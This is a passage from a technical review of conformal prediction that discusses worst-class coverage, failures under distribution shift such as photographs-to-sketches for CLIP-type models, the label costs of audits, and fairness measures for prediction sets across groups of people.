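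The unequal weights described earlier only reduce this problem. In one experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the 33 rarest of the 330 plant species ten times the weight of the others. With LAC, their method raised the weighted average of class coverage to 90.1%, from 65.6% with standard calibration. But each rare species had only 1.6% of the total weight, too little to guarantee that species' coverage.

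Their method can also satisfy several guarantees at once if the developer computes a threshold for each and uses the highest. With a separate guarantee for each class, this gives one threshold that satisfies them all. The hardest or rarest class would then determine that threshold, and prediction sets would be even larger than under classwise calibration.

### Minimising the worst shortfall directly

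Minimising MaxCE directly means finding, for a fixed average set size, the sets whose worst class has the highest coverage. If the true probabilities were known, the rule of Sadinle and colleagues described earlier would do this, since it gives the smallest sets that reach a required coverage level in every class. A developer could lower that level from 90% until the sets were small enough, for example to 80%, which would give a MaxCE of 0.10. No other rule with sets of that size could cover its worst class better, because a higher minimum would require larger sets.

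Classwise calibration with the LAC score is the practical version of this rule. With plenty of data and good classifier probabilities, it comes close to the lowest MaxCE possible for its set size, but the thresholds for rare classes are hard to estimate. The simultaneous calibration rule of Han and colleagues comes closest to controlling the true MaxCE, but it needs many more examples per class.

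*Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) adjusts a trained classifier with an objective that combines set size with the mean of the class coverages, so a gain in an easy class can offset a loss in a hard one. Replacing the mean with the minimum would bring the objective much closer to MaxCE, but the minimum depends on one class at a time and would be a noisy signal for training.

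*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) treats conditional coverage as a minimax problem, in which one part of the procedure minimises an error that another part maximises. The method can handle overlapping groups and sensitive attributes that are missing at prediction time.

A minimax method need not limit the worst coverage gap, despite its name. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) compares the guarantees of several methods, including MOPI, which appears to be the same minimax method. MOPI's guarantee limits the average squared difference between coverage and the target. With a 90% target, a group that makes up 0.1% of cases and has zero coverage adds only 0.001 × 0.9², or about 0.0008, to that average.

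The same comparison includes a bound by Duchi (2025) that does apply to each group and to the calibration data actually drawn. With m groups and n calibration cases, a group's shortfall is at most a constant times √(m log n / n_G), where n_G is the expected number of calibration cases in that group. For a few large groups, this can be a useful limit on the worst shortfall. With 1,000 groups of fifty cases each, the square root is about 15, so the bound is uninformative unless the constant is very small.

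## Worst-class coverage when the data change after calibration

All the guarantees so far assume exchangeability, which can fail when the data change after calibration. Coverage may still be good under such a distribution shift, but the hospital has to measure it or justify it with another assumption.

### Which changes affect class coverage

A class's coverage depends only on its threshold and on the distribution of scores among its own cases. If a class becomes more common but its cases look the same, its coverage doesn't change. Suppose the hospital's software moves to a specialist centre where 30% of scans are normal, 20% show a concussion, 10% a fracture, 20% a tumour and 20% a haemorrhage. If the class coverages stay at 96%, 92%, 88%, 80% and 65%, marginal coverage falls from 92.2% to 85%, but MaxCE is still 0.25.

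Statisticians call this label shift, where class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, explain that classwise calibration keeps its guarantee because a new haemorrhage is still exchangeable with the calibration haemorrhages. They consider the assumption reasonable in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. Standard calibration loses its marginal guarantee, and restoring it requires weighting each calibration example by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its old one.

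Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested a similar change on photographs grouped by class and one other feature, such as waterbirds on land. They calibrated on data in which class and feature matched 95% of the time, then lowered that share to 50%. Worst-group coverage varied by at most 3.7 percentage points with a shared threshold and 2.4 with separate ones. They did not test changes within a group.

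Only changes within a class can raise MaxCE. In an earlier example, coverage was 90% for one type of haemorrhage and 40% for another, which gave 65% overall because the two types were equally common. At a hospital where four in five haemorrhages are of the harder type, coverage would be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, and MaxCE would rise from 0.25 to 0.40 with the same software. A separate threshold for haemorrhage does not prevent this, because it is calibrated on the old mix of types.

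### From photographs to sketches

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, calibrated several methods on ImageNet photographs and applied the same thresholds to other versions of the dataset. Marginal coverage fell below the 90% target on all of them, including ImageNet-V2, whose creators had tried to match the original. The study also found coverage failures in many classes, but these were on long-tailed datasets such as plant photographs. Sharma and Dutta incorrectly cite it as showing that marginal coverage holds on ImageNet variants while class coverage fails.

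Sharma and Dutta's audit from August 2026 measures class coverage under shift. They tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three models trained on images paired with text. These models classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, so they need no training on the classes themselves. Sharma and Dutta calibrated each model on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, using the APS score and a 90% target. They applied the same threshold to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of the same 1,000 classes.

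| Result on sketches | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top guess | 48.3% | 56.1% | 66.3% |
| Marginal coverage | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Classes with coverage below 70% | 11.8% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Worst-class coverage | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average set size | 26.7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Marginal coverage is only about 4 points short, but MaxCE is 0.90 for all three models, the highest value possible, which means that each model's sets missed every sketch of at least one class. More than 100 classes fall below the 70% line, the noise limit described earlier, and this is far more than noise would produce. Noise can't explain the classes with zero coverage either. If all 1,000 classes had a true coverage of 20%, there would be about a 1% chance that the sets missed all fifty sketches of some class. The true MaxCE is therefore very probably above 0.70.

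The average again gives little warning: CLIP's average under-coverage (the "CCV gap" mentioned earlier) was only 0.068.

The shift caused only part of the failure, since the worst class had only about 20% coverage on ordinary photographs. Its effect depends on the type of image. On ImageNet-R, which has cartoons, paintings and other renditions of 200 classes, between 1% and 7% of classes were below the noise limit.

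### Why the failing classes are hard to predict

Classes that a model recognises poorly in sketches tend to have low coverage there. The rank correlation between a class's accuracy and its coverage was about 0.7 for each model. In the worst classes, the true label typically ranked between fifth and ninth among the model's guesses, so a slightly looser threshold would not have fixed these misses.

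Marginal coverage stays high because of the sketches the models classify correctly. When the top guess was correct, the set contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% when it was wrong. CLIP's top guess was correct for 48% of sketches, so coverage rates of 98% and 75% would give 0.48 × 98% + 0.52 × 75%, or 86%. Correct guesses do little to raise coverage for a class whose sketches the model nearly always misclassifies.

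Results on photographs barely predicted which classes would have low coverage on sketches. Sharma and Dutta compared each class's coverage on sketches with its coverage, accuracy, confidence and true-label probability on photographs, and the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.19. A developer could not have used any one of these measures to identify the classes at risk, though a combination might have done better.

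Larger models were more accurate but had the same problem. The largest SigLIP model reached 73% accuracy on sketches, but 11% of its classes were still below the noise limit. Changing the training data did not help either. Of six models trained on different collections, DFN was among the most accurate on photographs but had the largest share of classes below the limit (14.5%).

The same failure can occur without a shift. On photographs of 196 car models, CLIP had 90% marginal coverage and 18% worst-class coverage, even though the calibration and test photographs came from the same collection. On photographs of 101 dishes, which are easier to tell apart, every model's worst class was close to the noise limit. After Sharma and Dutta blurred the dish photographs, 52% of classes fell below the limit for OpenCLIP, but only 1% did for CLIP. In both cases, the failure seems to occur because some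 classes are much harder than others, and a shift can make more classes hard.

### Repairs without new labels

Sharma and Dutta tried several repairs on the sketches. The table gives the results for CLIP, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

| Method | What it uses from the sketches | Marginal coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard calibration | Nothing | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
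| Classwise calibration on photographs | Nothing | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered calibration on photographs | Nothing | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Images without labels | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Classwise calibration on sketches | Labelled images | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

On new photographs, classwise calibration raised worst-class coverage from about 20% to between 52% and 55%. On sketches, it did not change worst-class coverage, because a class's threshold for photographs poorly predicted the threshold it needed for sketches (rank correlation 0.09 to 0.20). About 55% of classes needed a looser threshold for sketches. Clustering did not solve this problem, because classes with similar scores on photographs may have quite different scores on sketches.

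Conf-OT adjusts the scores of the photographs and the unlabelled sketches together so that the predictions match the class frequencies in the calibration data. It nearly restored marginal coverage and cut average under-coverage from 0.068 to 0.037, but worst-class coverage stayed at or below 2% under every setting Sharma and Dutta tried. To check that their own version was not at fault, they ran the core routine from the original Conf-OT code, and worst-class coverage was again zero.

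Another method treats the model's top guess for each sketch as its true label and sets classwise thresholds from these guesses. This was much worse than doing nothing. Marginal coverage fell to between 61% and 71%, and 36% to 57% of classes were below the noise limit. The guesses are least reliable in the classes whose thresholds need the most correction.

Raising the target does not solve the problem either. With a target of 99.9%, CLIP's worst class reached only 31% coverage, and the average prediction set contained 453 labels.

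A developer can also keep only the small sets and pass the other cases to a person. With a limit of five labels, this kept 47% of the sketches for CLIP, with 88% coverage, and 74% for SigLIP, with 90% coverage. This may be sensible, but it avoids many of the difficult cases instead of covering them. It also has no coverage guarantee, because selecting cases by set size changes the population.

Only labelled sketches substantially raised coverage in the worst class. Sharma and Dutta describe the resulting 75% as still below target, but it is above the 70% noise limit, so a system with 90% true coverage in every class could produce it by chance.

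Fewer labels helped less. Worst-class coverage was 41% to 46% with ten labelled sketches per class and 50% to 55% with fifteen, which is 15,000 labels in total. This is roughly what classwise calibration achieves without any shift, when the worst of 1,000 classes typically has a true coverage of about 48% with ten examples per class. The new labels therefore appear to have removed the effect of the shift but not the error from small samples.

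### When old classwise thresholds still help

Old thresholds sometimes fail less badly than they did on the sketches. Han and colleagues applied standard and classwise calibration to the old data and compared them under several kinds of shift. Office-Home contains pictures of 65 classes of everyday objects, DomainNet covers 345 classes, and NTU-60 and N-UCLA record people performing actions. Each cell in the table gives the result for standard calibration, then classwise calibration, with a 90% target.

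| Change after calibration | Marginal coverage | Worst-tenth coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, clipart to photographs | 98.1%, 97.4% | 81.5%, 89.3% | 19.2%, 86.4% | 1.56, 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 97.2%, 94.5% | 86.9%, 78.0% | 45.6%, 61.7% | 4.88, 13.93 |
| CIFAR-100, added image noise | 83.8%, 82.4% | 56.4%, 70.6% | 38.7%, 66.9% | 2.56, 3.61 |
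| NTU-60, new people | 88.1%, 88.1% | 73.5%, 81.0% | 69.9%, 77.2% | 3.85, 4.74 |
| NTU-60 to N-UCLA, new sensor | 50.1%, 49.4% | 0%, 0.1% | 0%, 0.1% | 0.72, 0.75 |

On Office-Home, marginal coverage was well above the target, yet one class had only 19.2% coverage. Classwise thresholds reduced MaxCE from 0.708 to 0.036, but made the sets about twice as large. These figures come from averaging each class's coverage over ten splits and then taking the worst class. When the worst class is taken within each split instead, the average gain in worst-class coverage is 57 points rather than 67, with a gain in all ten splits.

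The DomainNet results show that MaxCE alone can mislead. Worst-class coverage improved in all ten splits, but worst-tenth coverage fell in all ten and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size.

With the new sensor, neither method helped. Han and colleagues write that no one could have predicted from the old thresholds alone which of these outcomes would occur.

### Why unlabelled data cannot determine the thresholds

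Han and colleagues prove that this uncertainty can remain even with unlimited labelled data from the old setting and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. They compare two possible worlds that produce identical data but need different thresholds. Suppose a hospital's new scanner shows a faint grey patch in ten of every 100 scans.

1. In the first world, the patches are harmless artefacts. Five of every 100 patients have a haemorrhage, all of them clearly visible, and a threshold of 0.60 covers 90% of them.
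2. In the second world, every patch is a haemorrhage, so 15 of every 100 patients have one. The software considers haemorrhage unlikely for the ten with patches and gives it a score of at least 0.85. A threshold below 0.85 would cover at most five of the 15 haemorrhages.
3. The scans are the same in both worlds, and so are the old labelled data. Any method that uses only these must return the same sets in both worlds. If it makes random choices, the sets have the same probabilities in both.
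4. To cover 90% of haemorrhages in the second world, the method can miss at most 1.5 of the 15 on average. It must therefore list haemorrhage for at least 8.5 of the ten patients with patches.
5. In the first world, those 8.5 listings are unnecessary. The average set is therefore at least 0.085 labels larger than it needs to be.

If patches appear in a share m of scans and clear haemorrhages in a share μ, the prediction sets contain on average at least m − α(m + μ) unnecessary labels per scan, provided this is positive. More unlabelled scans would allow a more precise estimate of m but would not help determine what the patches are.

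The result shows that no label-free method can guarantee coverage of every class in both worlds without making the sets larger than necessary in one of them. Coverage alone is possible without labels, since a method that lists every diagnosis achieves it in both worlds. The result does not show that label-free methods fail on every real shift, and the failures on the sketches could have other causes. Labelled scans would show which world is the real one, whereas the earlier impossibility result for individual inputs holds even with labelled data from the right population.

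### Assumptions that avoid the problem

A label-free method can work if the hospital knows enough about how the data changed. Label shift is the simplest case because the old classwise thresholds remain valid. Han and colleagues simulated label shift with 60 classes and found that the old classwise thresholds gave worst-class coverage of about 89%.

Covariate shift is the reverse assumption, that inputs change in frequency but each input keeps the same label probabilities. If grey patches were rare on the old scanner but meant the same thing there, the old diagnoses would show which of the two possibilities is true. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct for this shift by weighting calibration examples according to how much more common their inputs have become. Han and colleagues note that the correction also works class by class, as long as every kind of new input occurred in the old data.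 In practice, the correction requires estimating the weights, which is difficult for inputs as complex as images.

The change within each class might also be small. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) derives lower bounds on coverage for this case. Its method calibrates on the classifier's predicted labels for the new data, partly randomizing them when the classifier's confidence is low. In the paper's experiments, the method lost less coverage under shift but returned larger sets.

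Weighting based on the wrong assumption can make worst-class coverage lower than it would be with standard calibration. In the 60-class simulation of label shift, standard calibration with the LAC score had worst-class coverage of 88.7%, and weighting the examples as if for covariate shift lowered it to 79.9%. It may be impossible to tell from the old labels and the new inputs which assumption is right, as in the example of the two worlds, so the choice must be based on knowledge of where the data come from.

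### What a labelled audit costs

When such knowledge is unavailable, Han and colleagues recommend collecting labels from the new setting. Their audit applies the simultaneous calibration rule to these labels, one class at a time.

1. Collect m new labelled cases of a class and sort the scores of their true labels.
2. Choose δ, the acceptable chance that the audit fails, and divide it by 2K, where K is the number of classes.
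3. Find the smallest rank k for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability no more than δ/(2K). The k-th smallest score is the threshold.
4. If no rank satisfies this, make the threshold infinite, so that every set includes the label.

The rule works because the k-th smallest score is too low only if at least k of the m scores lie below the true 90% point of the class. Each score falls below that point with probability at most 90%, and the binomial formula gives the chance that k or more fall below it. The factor of two in 2K leaves half of δ for the opposite error, a threshold that is much too loose.

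With 60 classes and δ = 0.05, the allowance per class is 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The largest of m scores is too low with probability 0.9ᵐ, which first drops below this allowance at m = 74. The audit therefore needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, for every class to have a finite threshold.

These first finite thresholds are very loose. With 99 labels per class, the audit sets its threshold at the second-largest score, whereas ordinary classwise calibration uses the 90th smallest. In Han and colleagues' test on NTU-60 with new people, the audit's prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as the ordinary ones at 79 labels per class, 2.9 times at 99 and 2.3 times at 149.

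Ordinary classwise calibration on new labels gives smaller sets but no joint guarantee, and with few labels it can do worse than the old thresholds. In the same experiment, worst-tenth coverage was 75.7% with 19 new labels per class and 79.3% with the old thresholds, which were based on about 334 examples per class. The new labels gave higher worst-tenth coverage only once there were around 42 per class.

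Accurate thresholds require many more labels. If every threshold must be valid and within ε of the lowest valid one, the total number of labels grows in proportion to K·log K/ε². The factor K appears because each class needs its own labels, and log K appears because the thresholds must be right for all classes at once. Halving ε quadruples the total, and going from 60 classes to 600 multiplies it by about 16. Han and colleagues prove that no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate, though one that chooses its labels adaptively might.

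The same rate applies if ε is a margin in coverage instead of in the score. With 60 classes, keeping every class between 90% and 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes roughly 1,200 labels per class, or more than 70,000 in total, by an exact binomial calculation.

These totals assume that the hospital can collect as many cases of each class as it likes. If it labels scans as they arrive, the rarest class determines how many it must label. For a condition found in 4% of scans, it must label about 1,850 scans to get 74 cases. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest. Each class needed 91 labels for a finite threshold. After 31,395 randomly drawn labels, enough for 91 per class if spread evenly, 59% of the classes on average still had an infinite threshold.

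In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) use new labels for a less demanding goal than coverage in every class. They train a second model on some of the labelled cases to predict when the original classifier will be right, and calibrate on the rest. One version guarantees marginal coverage, and another guarantees coverage in groups of cases with high or low predicted reliability. Calibrating for a few groups takes far fewer labels than calibrating for hundreds of classes, but a single class can still have very low coverage within a group that reaches its target.

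## Coverage gaps between groups of people

Fairness law usually concerns groups of people rather than classes of cases. US law, for example, forbids discrimination by sex, race, age, disability, religion and several other characteristics. Coverage and MaxCE are calculated the same way for groups as for classes, using the members of each group instead of the cases in each class. Most research on fair prediction sets, however, measures the difference in coverage between groups.

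### Equalized coverage

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *With Malice Towards None*, introduced equalized coverage, which requires

P(Y ∈ C(X, A) | A = a) ≥ 1 − α for every group a,

where A is a protected attribute such as sex. To meet this requirement, they train one model on everybody's data and then calibrate it separately for each group. The guarantee of standard calibration then holds within each group. With a 90% target, 99 examples per group and no tied scores, every group gets between 90% and 91% coverage on average.

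This resembles classwise calibration but is easier to apply, because a hospital usually knows a patient's sex when it builds the set and can use one threshold for all labels.

Romano and colleagues developed the method for numerical predictions, but it extends to labels. One of their examples is a college that predicts applicants' later grades. Suppose the model initially predicts 3.0 to 3.4 for two applicants from different groups, and calibration widens the interval by 0.1 at each end for one group and 0.3 for the other. The final intervals are 2.9 to 3.5 and 2.7 to 3.7. Both groups get 90% coverage, and the college can see from the wider interval that the model predicts less accurately for the second group. Romano and colleagues think truly fair treatment would require equal coverage with intervals of equal length, and they consider unequal lengths a reason to collect more data.

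They prefer equalized coverage to equal error rates, which can conflict with accuracy. Tay-Sachs disease is about 100 times more common in Ashkenazi Jewish infants than in non-Jewish infants, so an accurate model would probably detect a smaller share of the cases among non-Jewish infants. Requiring equal detection rates would make its predictions less accurate. Equalized coverage leaves the predictions unchanged and reports how uncertain they are for each group. How to use that information is a separate policy decision.

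### Gaps and shortfalls

As with classes, groups can have equal coverage that falls short of the target, or unequal coverage that meets it. With a 90% target, 80% coverage for both women and men gives a gap of zero but a MaxCE of 0.10, while 99% for women and 91% for men gives a gap of 0.08 but a MaxCE of zero. The hospital could close the second gap without helping anyone, by lowering women's coverage to 91%.

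The two measures stay close as long as overall coverage reaches the target. Overall coverage is a weighted average of the groups' coverages, so at least one group must then be at or above the target. The distance from the best group to the worst is therefore at least as large as the worst group's shortfall. It can exceed the shortfall by at most α, because no group's coverage can be above 100%. Hence

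MaxCE ≤ largest gap ≤ MaxCE + α.

If the target is 90% and the largest gap is 0.04, every group has at least 86% coverage. This bound does not apply to the example with 80% coverage for both sexes, because overall coverage is also 80%.

### When every class and every group passes

Checking classes and groups separately can miss people who are badly served because of their particular combination of class and group. Suppose the hospital tests its software on 1,000 patients with either a concussion or a haemorrhage.

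| True diagnosis | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concussion | 342 of 360 (95%) | 418 of 440 (95%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Haemorrhage | 24 of 40 (60%) | 156 of 160 (97.5%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Both | 366 of 400 (91.5%) | 574 of 600 (95.7%) | 940 of 1,000 (94%) |

Both diagnoses and both sexes reach the 90% target, so MaxCE is zero over classes and zero over groups. But women with a haemorrhage have only 60% coverage, so MaxCE over the four combinations of diagnosis and sex is 0.30. Small subgroups make MaxCE noisier, but 16 misses among these 40 patients are far too many to be due to chance, since 90% coverage would produce about 4.

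Coverage could be even lower for a small group within a class, because high average coverage for the class doesn't guarantee high coverage for the group, just as high marginal coverage doesn't guarantee it for a small class. All 20 missed haemorrhage patients could be women, in which case coverage for women with haemorrhage would be 50%.

The hospital can fix this by setting a separate threshold for each combination of diagnosis and sex, if it has enough data. With 1,000 classes and nine groups, there are 9,000 combinations, and a finite threshold at a 90% target requires at least nine examples of each. The total is 81,000 labelled cases even if all combinations are equally common.

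### Equal opportunity of coverage

*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* makes a similar objection to equalized coverage. In it, Fangxin Wang and colleagues applied equalized coverage for women and men to the Adult income dataset, then sorted people into ten income brackets of equal size. Among low earners, the intervals covered women less often than men, even though the method had calibrated each sex separately.

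They therefore propose equal opportunity of coverage, which requires that people with the same true outcome have the same chance of being covered whatever their group, and that overall coverage reach the target. In the table above, women and men with a haemorrhage would need to have equal coverage, as would women and men with a concussion.

Giving each outcome the same coverage in every group generally conflicts with giving the groups exactly equal total coverage. Suppose the software covers 95% of concussions and 90% of haemorrhages in both sexes. A tenth of the women have a haemorrhage, compared with more than a quarter of the men, so total coverage is 94.5% for women and 93.7% for men. With two possible outcomes, both kinds of equality can hold only if the groups have the same mix of outcomes or both outcomes have the same coverage.

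Wang and colleagues state this as a theorem for any number of outcomes, but it can fail when there are three or more. Suppose coverage is 96% for normal scans and concussions and 80% for haemorrhages, in both sexes. Suppose also that a tenth of each sex has a haemorrhage, but men have more concussions than women. The sexes then have different mixes of outcomes, and coverage differs between outcomes, yet overall coverage is 94.4% for both sexes. Such cases depend on a coincidence, so the conflict is still likely in practice.

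Minimum coverage levels do not conflict in this way. If every cell has at least 90% coverage, then every class and every group does too, because their coverages are averages over cells. This is an advantage of a standard based on shortfalls, although such a standard may require more data and larger prediction sets.

Equal opportunity of coverage also allows an outcome to have low coverage, as long as the coverage is equally low in every group. The method that Wang and colleagues propose divides the outcomes into bins of equal size and chooses a coverage level for each bin, with a separate threshold for each group so that all groups reach that level. The levels must average 90%, and the method chooses them to make the intervals as narrow as possible. This favors low levels for bins that require wide intervals. A bin with 70% coverage for both sexes would meet the fairness condition, but MaxCE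 over bins would be 0.20.

### Bounding the gap for each label

In *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, Vadlamani and colleagues adapt several older fairness measures to prediction sets. Each compares how often the sets include a given label, such as "loan approved", across groups.

| Measure | Rate that should be similar in all groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | How often the set includes the label, among everyone |
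| Equal opportunity | How often the set includes the label, among people whose true label it is |
| Predictive equality | How often the set includes the label, among people with a different true label |
| Equalized odds | Both of the previous two rates |
| Predictive parity | How often the label is correct when the set includes it |

Equal opportunity is the closest to MaxCE because its rates are the coverages of the class-by-group cells, but it compares the cells of one class only with each other. If coverage for water jugs were 50% in every group, the gap would be zero, but MaxCE would be 0.40. The bound linking gaps to MaxCE does not help here, because one class can fall below the target even when overall coverage does not.

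The user chooses a largest acceptable gap, c, and the labels that matter, usually the favourable ones. A search then finds the thresholds.

1. For each label and group, select the calibration examples that fit the measure. For equal opportunity, these are the group's members whose true label is the one in question.
2. Start from the threshold of standard calibration and count the selected examples that score at or below it. If k of n do, the rate for a new case lies between k/(n+1) and (k+1)/(n+1).
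3. For each label, subtract the lowest lower bound of any group from the highest upper bound of any group.
4. If the result is above c, raise the threshold and try again. Keep the lowest threshold that passes.

Suppose c is 0.10 and the label is "loan approved". One group has 99 approved applicants in the calibration data, and the prediction sets include the label for 95 of them, so the group's coverage rate is between 95% and 96%. Another group has 49 approved applicants, and the sets include the label for 41, so its rate is between 82% and 84%. The gap could be as large as 14 points, which exceeds c, so the threshold is too strict. If a looser threshold raises the counts to 97 and 45, the ranges become 97% to 98% and 90% to 92%. The gap is then at most 8 points, and the threshold passes.

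Since the search only loosens the standard threshold, it keeps the marginal guarantee and can't close a gap by lowering anyone's coverage. It also applies the same thresholds to every group, so a lender could use it without knowing applicants' race when making decisions. But everyone's sets have to grow to help one group. The threshold can become so loose that every set contains every label, and all gaps disappear. This happened in some experiments on predicting people's level of education, where the search used a single threshold for all labels.

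The main tests used American Community Survey data with about 1.66 million records. One task was to predict which of four income brackets a person was in, with nine racial groups and a 90% coverage target. Vadlamani and colleagues applied the four-fifths rule, which US regulators use to detect discrimination in hiring. It requires the lowest group's selection rate to be at least 0.8 times the highest group's. Here, a label is "selected" when the prediction set includes it. Each cell in the table gives the worst ratio for any label checked, followed by the average set size.

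| Score | Standard calibration | Search, one threshold for all labels | Search, one threshold per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 0.40, 2.21 labels | 0.82, 3.56 labels | 0.80, 2.67 labels |
| RAPS | 0.39, 2.17 labels | 0.85, 3.61 labels | 0.79, 2.75 labels |
| LAC | 0.36, 2.11 labels | 0.80, 3.42 labels | 0.80, 2.68 labels |

Using a separate threshold for each label roughly doubled the ratio and added about half a label to the average set. With a single threshold, the average set contained most of the four brackets, because the label with the largest disparity determined the threshold for every label.

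These ratios do not measure coverage. If incomes differ between racial groups, even perfect one-label sets can fail the four-fifths rule, so some of the labels the search adds to pass the test are likely to be wrong. The equal opportunity measure avoids this problem because it counts only people for whom the label is correct. On the income data, the search also met every equal opportunity limit that Vadlamani and colleagues tried, from 0.05 to 0.20.

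They also compared the search with BatchGCP, a method by Jung and colleagues that adjusts the threshold according to the groups a person belongs to. BatchGCP aims for 90% coverage in every group, but it left several racial groups well below that level on both the income and the education data. Its four-fifths ratio on the education data was 0.58, compared with 0.01 for standard calibration and 0.78 for the search. With the search, the average set on the education data grew from 2.98 labels to 4.73 out of six, although Vadlamani and colleagues write that the search had little effect on set size. Their description is roughly true of the income data.

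Combining attributes made the disparities larger. On data from a Slovak social network, with APS and standard calibration, the ratio was 0.80 between the sexes and 0.81 between two regions, but 0.72 across the four combinations of sex and region. With a single threshold, the search raised the 0.72 to 0.79, while the average set size grew from 2.49 to 3.04 labels. The groups and labels shared only about 2,200 calibration examples, and some measured gaps were slightly above the 0.10 limit.

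### When hospitals cannot pool their data

Srinivasan, Vadlamani and colleagues (2025), in *FedCF*, extend the search to organisations that cannot share individual records. Each hospital counts its own patients in every cell and how many of them score below the proposed threshold. A central server combines the counts into bounds on each cell's coverage. If K hospitals have M patients in a cell between them, and S of those patients score at or below the threshold, the usual weighting by sample size gives

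S/(M+K) ≤ coverage ≤ (S+K)/M.

If five hospitals have 200 women with a haemorrhage in total and 180 of them are covered, the range is 87.8% to 92.5%. Pooling the same patients into one dataset would narrow it to 89.6% to 90.0%. The range is wider for separate hospitals because the method doesn't assume that their patients are alike.

Each cell needs at least 2K/c patients in total across the K hospitals to keep the gap within c without listing every label. With five hospitals and a limit of 0.05, the minimum is 200 patients per cell. One hospital may have very few of these patients, as long as the others have enough to reach the total.

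### Searching for groups nobody listed

All these methods need a list of groups, and the list may leave out the worst-served people. *Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) proposed worst-slab coverage to search for them. A slab is a slice of the population between two parallel boundaries.

1. Pick a random direction v, which gives each feature a weight, and compute each person's weighted sum of features, vᵀX.
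2. Find the range from a to b that has the lowest coverage while still containing at least a share δ of the people.
3. Repeat for 1,000 random directions and report the lowest coverage found.

For example, a direction might combine age and blood pressure, and the worst slab might contain older patients with unusually low blood pressure. Coverage measured on the worst slab has the downward bias described earlier.

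Slabs have straight edges, so they can miss groups with more complicated shapes. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a classifier that fails for white women and Black men but works for Black women and white men. If the four groups are equally large, coverage looks equal when compared by race alone or by sex alone.

Their version of the measure replaces the weighted sum with a quadratic function that also includes products of features. They tested it on simulated data with ten features, in which one group defined by such a function was harder to predict. When a slice had to contain at least a fifth of the cases, the lowest coverage found was 67.4% with the quadratic version and 74.8% with ordinary slabs. When it had to contain at least half, the figures were 82.9% and 84.2%.

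Xu and colleagues treat the lower figures as better because the aim is to find the worst group, but a more flexible search also finds more slices that look bad by chance. In their error bound for the quadratic search, the allowance for noise grows in proportion to the number of features. Running both searches on prediction sets known to be valid would show how much of the difference is noise.

### Protecting the groups that a search finds

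*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (Zhou and Sesia, 2024) presents adaptively fair conformal prediction (AFCP), a method that both finds badly covered groups and raises their coverage. For each new person, it selects at most one attribute from a list of sensitive attributes.

1. Give the new person a provisional label and add them to the calibration data.
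2. Build a set for each person in the enlarged data by calibrating on everyone else, and record whether it misses their label.
3. For each attribute, find the group with the highest miss rate. Select the attribute with the worst such group if a statistical test indicates that the rate is above α, and otherwise select none.
4. If an attribute is selected, build a set by calibrating only on people who share the new person's value of it, such as the same sex.
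5. Repeat this for every possible provisional label. The final set contains every label that appears in any of these sets or in the standard one.

Choosing a group and calibrating on the same data normally breaks exchangeability, because the calibration cases influenced the choice and the new case did not. The method restores exchangeability by including the new case in the choice under every possible provisional label. Zhou and Sesia prove that the final sets have at least 90% coverage for the groups defined by the selected attribute, even if the statistical test in step 3 is only approximate.

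One test of AFCP used simulated diagnoses with three sensitive attributes: five age groups, four regions and two colours, blue and grey. Blue patients made up a tenth of the population and were harder to diagnose. Standard calibration covered them too rarely. Calibrating separately for each of the 40 combinations of attributes gave blue patients good coverage but very large sets. Even with 1,000 calibration cases, the 20 blue combinations have only about five cases each, too few for a finite threshold.

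AFCP reached the target coverage for blue patients with sets only slightly larger on average than the standard ones. In small samples it often selected no attribute, which left blue patients slightly under-covered. The results were similar on 12,960 applications to nursery schools. Both tests suited the method because Zhou and Sesia designed the data so that a single attribute identified the disadvantaged group. For the nursery data, they added noise to the labels of families with one type of parental occupation and removed 90% of those families.

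FAREG, a method from Xu and colleagues, learns the badly covered group instead of choosing it from a list. A neural network compresses each person's features and estimates the probability that the person belongs to that group. Training minimizes the group's coverage while keeping the group above a minimum size. The network also has to reconstruct the original features, which helps users see what defines the group. FAREG then draws several groups from the estimated probabilities, calibrates on each one, and combines the resulting prediction sets with the standard one.

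In a simulation where a combination of sex and colour defined the badly served group, FAREG was the only method to reach 90% coverage for that group at every sample size. A version of AFCP that could select two attributes also reached 90% with 500 or more cases, but its prediction sets were considerably larger. FAREG also did best on the nursery data, where Xu and colleagues had again added noise to the labels of a chosen group.

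FAREG's coverage guarantee needs more scrutiny than these results do. The network learns the groups from the calibration data, and FAREG then calibrates on the same data. It does not use the provisional labels that keep Zhou and Sesia's proof valid. Overfitting would probably make the prediction sets too large rather than too small, because training selects people whose labels the sets have missed.

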